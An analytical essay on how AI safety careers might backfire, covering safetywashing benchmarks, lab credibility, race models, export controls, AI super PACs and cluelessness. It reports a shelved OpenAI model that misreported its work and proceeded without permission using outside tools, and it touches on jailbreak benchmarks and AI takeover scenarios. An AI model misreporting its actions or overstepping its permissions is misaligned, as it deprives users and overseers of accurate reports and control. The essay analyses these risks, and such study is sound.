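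This seems right about the long run. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, before OpenAI built GPT-1. It is less clear that another company would have scaled it up so soon. According to Hao, Google's leaders rejected a proposal to pool their computing power for one giant model even after GPT-3, and changed course only after ChatGPT. She concludes that only OpenAI would have taken the path it did. Ngo, who is otherwise very critical of the companies, thinks this is overstated, because chips kept getting cheaper and someone would eventually have tried it.

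The safety-minded founders therefore probably gained influence but also sped up the arrival of dangerous AI. If they brought it forward by two to four years, and each lost year again adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction, they added two to four points. If the chance would have been 20% under less careful leaders, the founders would have to reduce it by between a tenth and a fifth to make up for the lost time. A leading company that was much more careful than the alternative might achieve this. Anthropic's six-week training delay is some evidence that its leaders are more careful, but the forecast that the delay would gain the world only a few days is a reason to doubt that one careful company can do much alone.

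The argument also assumes that the alternative leaders would have been careless. When Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, Google's leading AI company was DeepMind, and one of its founders had warned about AGI. Amodei's main rival when he left to build a safer company was OpenAI, which he had helped put in the lead. As with RLHF, the people who would otherwise have done the work had often cited safety as a reason for doing it too.

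The argument is even weaker for someone who joins a frontier company now, because one extra engineer on a pretraining team speeds the company up but has little say in how carefully it proceeds.

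## Safety work that lends AI companies credibility or gives false assurance

Someone who joins a frontier AI company to work on safety can do harm without making its models more capable. Respected safety researchers make a company look responsible, which can help it recruit, raise money and persuade politicians that it needs little regulation. Their work can also give false assurance if weak tests or partial fixes lead people to believe a problem is solved and stop taking precautions.

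Lending a company credibility and giving false assurance are separate harms, and safety work can do one without the other. Excellent research may lend a company more credibility than mediocre research, and an evaluator with no ties to any company can give false assurance by publishing a test that misses the real danger. Safetywashing means presenting work or a company as making AI safer when it mainly advances capabilities or reputation, and it can involve either harm.

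There is little direct evidence of how much credibility safety staff give AI companies, but we can estimate how much they would have to help with recruitment to cancel out the benefit of their research. If a year of the whole field's safety research is worth a year's delay, as assumed earlier, one researcher's year is worth about nine hours. Each year, an average capabilities researcher brings AI forward by about an hour and a half. The safety researcher would therefore have to draw about six extra people into capabilities work, not counting those who move from a rival company, to do as much harm as good. Most safety researchers probably don't attract that many, but a famous one might, and helping a company avoid a useful law could do much more harm than helping it recruit.

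The defence that someone else would have taken the job is weak here. Another researcher may have the same skills, but hiring them doesn't give the company the first person's reputation.

### How an informative test can make things worse

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, 20 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and a company's routine precautions prevent three-quarters of the disasters these models would otherwise cause. Researchers then invent a test that catches half of the dangerous models and never flags a safe one. The company doesn't release any model the test flags.

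| What the company does | Disasters per 100 models |
|---|---|
| Takes precautions with every model and has no test | 5 |
| Uses the test and keeps its precautions for models that pass | 2.5 |
| Uses the test and drops its precautions for models that pass | 10 |

The test does provide information, because a model that passes has an 11% chance of being dangerous instead of 20%. The test does harm if the company treats 11% as zero. Dropping the precautions would reduce the number of disasters only if the test caught more than three-quarters of the dangerous models.

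### Measuring safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used three steps to reach the earlier finding that about half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to capabilities:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of capabilities, such as mathematics and reasoning, and put the tests on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most, to give each model a single capabilities score. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results.
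3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

When there are no ties, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only in that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. The correlation ranges from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

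For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low. They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for research on scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
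| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
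| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

On some safety problems, more capable models tend to be less safe. Safety researchers have more reason to work on these problems, because companies won't solve them just by building better models.

Two measures of the same property can give very different results. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

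Companies can also misuse a good benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions that are too ambiguous to answer and a second set, included only for comparison, that gives enough information to answer. Scores on the second set had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, yet Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety result. Ren and colleagues also criticize researchers who describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants, and the habit of counting anything by a well-known safety team as safety research.

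The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only 26 models. A measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 70%, so it is hard to separate high correlations from low ones. The same research group helped create several of the benchmarks that come out well, including WMDP and MACHIAVELLI, but it also helped create ETHICS, which comes out badly.

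A high correlation also doesn't show that a safety technique is useless. A technique that makes a model more truthful but no more capable is still progress. Ren and colleagues accept that people can use benchmarks to look for such improvements, but say developers tend to ignore rules about how to use a benchmark once it becomes popular. Their criticism of scalable oversight seems too harsh, because QuALITY only supplies difficult questions for the experiments, and its correlation with capabilities is little evidence of whether the supervision works.

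In 2025 Ren and other researchers published a follow-up, *The MASK Benchmark*, which measures honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This supports the original argument that a company can't rely on general progress to make its models honest, and shows that researchers can design tests that distinguish honesty from accuracy.

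### What would count as influence

The main defence of joining a frontier company's safety team is that safety staff change what the company does. If it would have done the same without them, they make it look safer without affecting its decisions.

Raemon, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024) that OpenAI could restore trust only through "costly actions" that a company would be very unlikely to take if it wanted safety staff for appearances. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) similarly recommends looking at a company's large expenditures and other costly investments, and not just at its statements or the opinions of its employees, whom companies select partly for believing in their plans.

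Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's safety staff have influence and a 50% chance that they are there for show. If 90% of companies with influential staff publish a safety policy, and 80% of the others do too, seeing a policy raises the chance of influence only to 53%. Seeing a safety team block a release is much better evidence. If this happens at 30% of companies with influential staff and 10% of the others, seeing it raises the chance from 50% to 75%. Not seeing it lowers the chance only to 44%, because even influential staff may rarely need to block a release.

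If a company spends money on safety or keeps promises to its own disadvantage, that is good evidence that it cares about more than its image, because a company that cared only about its image would rather do neither.

### Safety policies and safety teams

Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in 2023, which requires stronger safeguards as models gain more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's example seems to have influenced both, according to 80,000 Hours.

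That is plausible, but the order of events doesn't prove it. The British government had asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and METR, an independent evaluator then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea of such policies. People outside the companies therefore deserve some of the credit, which weakens the argument that someone has to join a company to influence it.

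Companies have also loosened these policies. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its 2023 policy, to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Some revision is reasonable, because companies wrote the first policies before they knew how the tests would work. But these changes relax the rules when following them would hurt the company most. Anthropic's six-week training delay later in 2026 is better evidence of influence than the policy was, because the company accepted a disadvantage.

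OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest case of a company failing to give safety work the resources it promised. The team worked on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company had at the time. In spring 2024 several senior members left, citing a lack of support, and the team had reportedly not received the computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. In February 2026 it dissolved its Mission Alignment team too.

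Dissolving a team doesn't prove that a company has abandoned the work, since the members may continue it elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's failure to provide the promised computing power is more damaging. The promise made OpenAI look serious about safety as soon as it was announced, but the company would only have had to pay for the computing power later.

Outsiders have also had trouble finding out what safety staff thought. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Raemon points out that silence from people who left before then is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied. Current employees may be cautious too, especially since OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

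### The model that OpenAI shelved

The best evidence of influence at OpenAI is more recent. In September 2026 the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

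News organisations described OpenAI's decision differently. Beaumont (2026) called it a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, while CBS News said in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the company had chosen not to release the model. Zeff reported that OpenAI would work on the safety of future models instead, which suggests a cancellation.

In either case, safety tests changed a release, which Zeff described as rare for a major developer. A more capable model also got worse results, so OpenAI's tests avoided the problem Ren and colleagues had found of safety tests that just measure capabilities.

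OpenAI may have had other reasons for the decision. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so a company with no interest in catastrophic risks might have held it back too. OpenAI was also under political pressure. According to Beaumont, it had recently disclosed that its AI agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. OpenAI also gave up little by holding the model back, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

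The case therefore shows that safety staff can stop a release when safety and commercial interests align. It is weaker evidence that they could stop the release of a model that customers like but that is dangerous in ways customers wouldn't notice, which is where independent influence would matter most.

### Whether to advertise jobs at OpenAI

Career advisers can also lend a company credibility. In July 2024, Raemon asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI's vacancies, mainly because of the broken promise to the Superalignment team, the secret agreements, and evidence that Sam Altman had misled the company's board. Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but thought they would need unusual skill and a clear plan, and that a job board couldn't select for either.

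Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that he had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but that the board recommends roles, not organisations. It had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless company should have good security, because the world is safer if its models don't leak. He also thought talented people could do important safety work there even if the company prioritised capabilities over safety.

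This defence is strongest for security jobs, where the benefit doesn't depend much on the employer's motives, and Raemon chose not to dispute it there. They disagreed more about a vacancy for an alignment researcher. Raemon guessed there was a 60% chance it was really a capabilities job with a safety label, and asked how Barnes would know. Barnes said he did not expect the team to be lying outright about its work. He would reconsider if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI made its stated goal less focused on safety.

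Raemon thought this relied too much on OpenAI's statements, given the company's record. Barnes's publication test is useful because other organisations can benefit from published research even if OpenAI ignores it. But the test can't show whether the team influences OpenAI, which could publish its researchers' papers and still overrule their advice.

Another commenter, Elizabeth, asked who would make a better decision because of the listing. Anyone qualified to do safety research at OpenAI has already heard of the company, so the listing might mainly persuade people who were undecided. Jeff Kaufman, who had defended a broad job board, agreed that such listings had little value but thought they also did little harm. How much harm they do depends on how readers interpret them. Owen Cotton-Barratt expected many to take a listing as an endorsement of the employer, but said he would become more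 sympathetic to the board's approach if a survey found that fewer than 10% did. He suggested separate sections for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and for roles that might be valuable despite the employer.

80,000 Hours kept listing jobs at OpenAI but strengthened its warnings. By March 2026, it said on its job board's OpenAI page that it did "not recommend almost any roles" at the company. It still listed 30 roles there in safety, policy and security because it thought OpenAI might create AGI within a decade, in which case safety and security work there could be extremely important.

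This seems a reasonable compromise. A prominent warning removes much of the implied endorsement, and security specialists who had never considered OpenAI can still find the jobs. But other job boards can give OpenAI the credibility that 80,000 Hours now tries to withhold. In mid-2026 Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised an alignment research job at OpenAI under the label "Direct high impact on an important cause", though no one can tell from a job description whether the job will have that impact.

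## Policy work and advocacy that could provoke races or backlash

People who don't want to help an AI company, directly or by lending it credibility, often turn to policy and advocacy. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he sees no way to reach a low level of risk unless government policy plays an important role. But a law or a public campaign can affect every AI company at once, so mistakes in policy can also do more damage than mistakes in one laboratory. Work on AI governance, meaning how governments and companies control AI, could backfire in four main ways:

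- Warnings that AI will be extremely powerful could convince governments or companies that they have to build it first.
- Restrictions on a rival country could push it to build a stronger industry of its own.
- Campaigns could turn AI safety into a partisan fight, or provoke the industry into organising against regulation.
- Rules that keep dangerous AI away from most people could leave a few people with too much power.

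### A model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to study how competition affects safety. Their model works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
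3. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. The number e measures enmity. It is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins, and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

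Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives:

s = μ / (en), up to a maximum of 1

More competitors lower safety because each team is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by cutting corners.

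The result depends on what teams know about each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability will take fewer precautions if it is weak, to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses its safety level s based on its lead Δ over the second team: s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes few precautions when a rival is close behind.

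Using the formulas from the paper with μ = 2, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Teams know only their own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. Going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3% when teams know only their own capability, μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little.

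The percentages are not forecasts, and the model makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome, so coming second is worthless except to a team that is glad its rival won. It also assumes that precautions always slow development. Some do, but a company may also lose customers if its AI system misreports its own work, so competition can encourage some kinds of safety.

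The most important assumption for advocacy is that every team understands the danger. Karnofsky thinks this is false for AI. He said that many developers don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly. This argument also supports his employer's decision to compete. But if he is right about those developers, they will take few precautions, however much they trust their rivals, unless they first hear a convincing warning.

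### Warnings can start races or talks

Most public warnings about AI present it as both powerful and dangerous, so their overall effect is hard to predict. Believing that AI will be dangerous can persuade teams to take more care, but believing that it will be powerful can bring more teams into the race and make each of them more afraid of losing.

Fear of a rival can start a project, as the history of the atomic bomb shows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an enormous explosion. He kept this to himself until war broke out, when he began to fear that Germany would build a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to the paper, this triggered Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort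 to build the bomb, because he had come to think he had overestimated the German threat. OpenAI's founding was similar, since Altman wanted someone other than Google to build powerful AI first.

Talks between the United States and China show that the same fears can lead to cooperation. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

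The agreements are modest. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

It is also unclear how much credit advocates deserve, because both governments had their own military reasons to talk. The talks are evidence against the view that telling leaders about powerful AI can only make them race. But a president who believes in superintelligence has a stronger reason both to win and to negotiate, and both countries are still trying to win.

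### Export controls and Chinese chips

The United States began restricting Huawei's access to advanced chips and chipmaking machinery in 2019, extended the restrictions to all of China in October 2022, and added to them in 2023 and 2024 (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). Some people who worry about AI risk support the controls because they want the United States to stay ahead. Karnofsky thinks this is a legitimate goal. He argued that a country with a big lead may be better placed to propose that everyone slow down, because when countries are close, one could win by breaking the agreement.

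The race model partly supports him, since a leader with public capabilities chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is enmity. But controls can increase enmity as well as the lead. If the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.8. If the controls double enmity to 1, they must also double the lead to keep safety at 0.8.

The controls might also fail to increase the lead. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that depriving China of American chips would push it to develop its own more effectively. Recent sales figures seem to support this. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) gives these shares of the Chinese market for AI chips:

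| Date | Nvidia | Huawei | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | About 95% | Not given | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang |
| 2025 | About 40% | About 40% | Estimate by the research firm Bernstein |
| 2026 | About 8% | About 50% | Bernstein forecast |

By the time the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip in China, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead. Huawei's founder has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

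However, market shares don't show how much computing power China has. ABC News also quotes an analyst who says that demand for AI chips in China still exceeds supply, and smugglers continue to bring in Nvidia's. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits, enough capacity to package chips, and unrestricted access to fast memory. Huawei's best chips are roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures, but that is of limited use if the company can't make enough of them.

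The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an argument that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers have to learn to use scarce computing power efficiently. But efficient methods would also help a developer with plenty of chips, so Chinese companies might have been further ahead if they had both.

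US export controls on chips have probably left China with less computing power in the short run and a more independent chip industry in the long run. Someone who expects the most important decisions about AI to come within a few years has good reason to think the controls increased the American lead, but over 20 years they might reduce it. Washington imposed them for national security reasons, so an analyst who supported them because of AI risk probably deserves only a small share of the credit or blame.

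### State AI bills and the industry's money

The political fight over AI in the United States tests more directly whether advocacy provokes a backlash. As state legislators proposed AI safety laws, investors and executives began funding super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described their aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

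The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, followed a few months later with significant backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First.

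AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The most expensive fight was the June congressional primary of Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, and he lost.

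Bores's defeat is weak evidence about whether voters reject regulation or whether the industry's money influences elections, because he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, and far more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. Even so, a legislator who watched that race might well decide to avoid AI safety.

The industry did badly after that. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In its largest contested race, two linked committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money cryptocurrency and AI committees spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.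 She argues that the crypto committees' power in Congress came largely from lawmakers' fear of them, and that their losses have weakened it. The same is probably true of Leading the Future, though it still has just over $20 million.

State AI bills therefore helped provoke an expensive counter-campaign, but it has achieved little so far. The clearest cost is the money spent opposing that campaign. Public First spent $15 million on Bores, which could have saved about 2,700 people through malaria nets at $5,500 a life. Its donors might never have given that money to global health, but someone deciding between the two causes should make the comparison.

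The evidence on polarisation is mixed. Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, and Sledge describes the backlash against AI as bipartisan. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress, which could make AI a more partisan issue. Voters angry about data centres and jobs may also support laws that do little to prevent a catastrophe.

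Polarisation can also happen on a much smaller scale. Karnofsky said he had heard many stories of people who do great safety work but annoy someone important. Nobody would notice most of these failures, so advocates are likely to underestimate how often they happen.

### Fewer AI projects or more

Some rules could do harm even if they pass easily and work as planned. Wiblin pointed out that people who fear losing control of AI usually want fewer projects, more restrictions and tighter control of computing power. People who fear that a small group will use AI to seize power want the opposite, with AI spread so widely that nobody gains a decisive advantage. He considers both fears legitimate.

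For example, suppose a licensing law allows only a few companies to train the most capable models. It lowers the chance that people lose control of AI from 10% to 8%, but raises the chance that a small group seizes power from 3% to 4%. If both outcomes are equally bad, the law is worth having. If a small group seizing power is more than twice as bad as losing control to AI, the law does more harm than good. Someone could reasonably think it is that much worse, since Karnofsky thinks a human who took over the world might be more likely than an AI to inflict suffering deliberately. The race model leaves out this problem because, in the model, a safe AI is a success even if the winner is a dictator.

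Most AI policies centralise or decentralise power, so Karnofsky puts their chance of doing harm close to 50%. He added that technical research has the same problem, because policymakers will respond to how solvable alignment looks. Wiblin suggested developing policies for both dangers, so that governments could choose later. Karnofsky replied that giving a government an option is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in power or how they will use it.

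Some measures reduce both dangers at once. One is to stop attackers, whether people or other AIs, from secretly training a model to serve them. Karnofsky noted that this helps even if only some companies do it. If attackers compromise seven companies out of ten, the world still has three with trustworthy AI. Preventing theft helps less when only some companies do it, because a government that can't steal a model from one company can steal a similar one from another.

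Even protecting AI from sabotage could make a race more likely. Wiblin mentioned an argument that the United States and China might avoid racing if each feared that the other had sabotaged its AI. Karnofsky thought they might race anyway, for fear that the other side would. Protection from sabotage seems more likely to help than to harm, which is less clear for a licensing law.

### The unilateralist's curse

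Advocates may do more harm as a group than any of them would expect to do alone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people want to do good and any one of them can act without the others' agreement. The person who acts is usually the one with the most favourable estimate of the action's value, so the problem is a group version of the optimiser's curse.

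Suppose a public campaign would really do harm, with a value of −1. Ten people each estimate its value, with independent errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard error of 1. One person will wrongly think the campaign is worthwhile if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability p of about 15.9%. The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

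If each person independently has a 15.9% chance of going ahead with the campaign, the chance that at least one does is about 50% with four people and about 82% (1 − 0.841¹⁰) with ten. The campaign will probably go ahead even though all ten mean well and none is biased.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should partly defer to the group. They could follow existing laws and customs, or hold a vote and accept the result. Requiring at least six of the ten people to vote in favor cuts the chance that the harmful campaign goes ahead from 82% to about 0.2%. When a vote is impractical, each person can imagine how the others would vote, or act only if the benefits look large. With four people, and if good and bad campaigns are equally common, the best rule in one version of their model is for each person to act only if they estimate the campaign's value at above +1. This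 lowers the chance of launching the harmful campaign from 50% to about 9%.

Caution also stops some good campaigns. If a campaign's true value is +1 and four people each act on any positive estimate, at least one will almost certainly launch it. Under the stricter rule, the chance is about 94%. That loss is small in the model, but members of real groups often share the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct. A vote among people able to act may also leave out those who decided long ago that such campaigns were harmful and went into other work.

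Deference can also silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of the others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in history, which is a central objection to their proposal in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. Both explanations are possible, but they make the historical record hard to use as evidence for either side.

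### Staying silent also affects policy

The same mathematics applies when any one person can stop something good. Suppose ten researchers must all sign a joint warning whose true value is +1. If each signs only when they think the warning is worthwhile, there is an 82% chance that at least one refuses. Letting any worried member block the group would therefore prevent good campaigns as often as letting any member act alone would produce bad ones.

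Advocates can also reply that if they stayed silent, legislators would hear mostly from voters whose main concern is data centres and from Leading the Future's donors, who have a financial interest in light regulation whether or not anyone campaigns for safety. And if speaking up has a 51% chance of being better than silence, staying silent is still slightly more likely to be the wrong choice.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks keeping quiet is always safe, but a weaker one to someone choosing between AI advocacy and global health, because global health work saves lives while leaving AI policy to others. For advocacy to be the better choice, its benefit over silence has to exceed the value of those lives, so an advocate needs some reason to think their own contribution will improve policy.

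## When no probability can be put on the sign of the effect

Some philosophers argue that when we count effects over the whole future, we can't say whether work on AI safety is more likely to help or to harm. They think the evidence doesn't support numbers as exact as an advocate's 51% chance of improving policy, or Karnofsky's estimate that the long-run odds are barely above half. That would undercut the argument that the size of the stakes justifies AI careers, which holds only if AI safety work is more likely to help than to harm. It might also undercut the case for global health.

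### Simple and complex cluelessness

Every act has effects that nobody can foresee. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. This can change which children they conceive, and those children and their descendants will affect the world for thousands of years. The effects don't fade with time or reliably cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be one unit of good or one unit of harm, the total will typically be around 100 units (the square root of 10,000) from zero. That could easily outweigh the good of helping her across the road.

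The philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that this should not trouble anyone. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which failing to help her does. The two stories deserve the same probability, so they don't affect which act has the higher expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

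Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have specific reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects than another, specific reasons to expect it to have worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is malaria nets. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Foreign donors who pay for nets might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they balance, or that a claim has a 50% probability just because the evidence about it is inconclusive.

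AI safety work has the same structure. The reasons to think that RLHF made models safer are quite different from the reasons to think that it drew investors into a race, and we can't appeal to symmetry to weigh one against the other. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that even the simple cases are a problem, but the challenge to AI careers depends only on the complex ones.

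### A range instead of a number

Greaves explores representing complex cluelessness with imprecise probabilities. A person then has a range of probabilities, containing every one the evidence allows, instead of a single probability. Suppose that the chance of an AI career helping could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. If the career always does either good or harm, and the two are equally large, its expected value is (2p − 1)B, where p is again the chance of helping and B is the upside. This is −0.2B when p is 0.4 and +0.2B when p is 0.6, so the sign is undetermined however large B is.

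Someone with imprecise probabilities has a range of probabilities and thinks the evidence doesn't determine how much weight each one should get. They therefore can't take an average, as someone who was unsure which probability is right could.

They therefore need a new rule for comparing options. Under the usual one, an option is better than another only if its expected value is higher at every probability in the range. The table applies this rule to an AI career with an upside of 10,000 lives and a global health career that saves 200, ignoring the long-run effects of the health career for now.

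| Chance that the AI career helps | Expected lives saved | Sign of the AI career | Better career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 to 0.6 | 400 to 2,000 | Positive | AI |
| 0.505 to 0.6 | 100 to 2,000 | Positive | Neither |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −2,000 to 2,000 | Undetermined | Neither |
| 0.4 to 0.505 | −2,000 to 100 | Undetermined | Global health |

Whether the AI career has positive expected value is a separate question from whether it is better than global health. In the second row, the AI career's expected value is certainly positive, but it may or may not be higher than that of global health. In the last row, global health is the better choice even though the sign of the AI career's expected value is undetermined.

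Neither career is better, but that doesn't make them equally good. If they were, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But if the chance of helping is 0.4 to 0.6, neither is better even when the health career saves 300 lives instead of 200. The health career would have to save more than 2,000 lives to be better at every probability in the range. Philosophers call this insensitivity to small improvements, and it is a sign that two options can't be ranked.

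### What could reverse the long-run sign

People who think the range includes both good and bad odds for AI safety have two kinds of reason. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, separates doubts about whether the work makes a bad outcome less likely from doubts about whether avoiding that outcome would make the future better. The routes to harm through capabilities, false assurance and races are mostly of the former kind. Over the very long run, three considerations raise the latter:

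- AI systems may have welfare of their own. If they can suffer, keeping them under human control could mean keeping vast numbers of them in terrible conditions. But campaigning for their interests could win dangerous systems the sympathy they need to take over.
- Human control may be worse than some kinds of AI control. Cruel or fanatical people could use AI to make their values permanent, whereas an AI that took over might leave people a small share of the universe to live in as they liked.
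- A surviving future may contain great suffering. Preventing extinction also preserves whatever suffering the survivors and their successors go on to cause, and if they settle other planets, the total could dwarf everything in history so far.

Each of these has a plausible counterpart. Humans might treat AI systems well, an AI that seized power might itself create minds that suffer, and a civilisation that survives might be wonderful.

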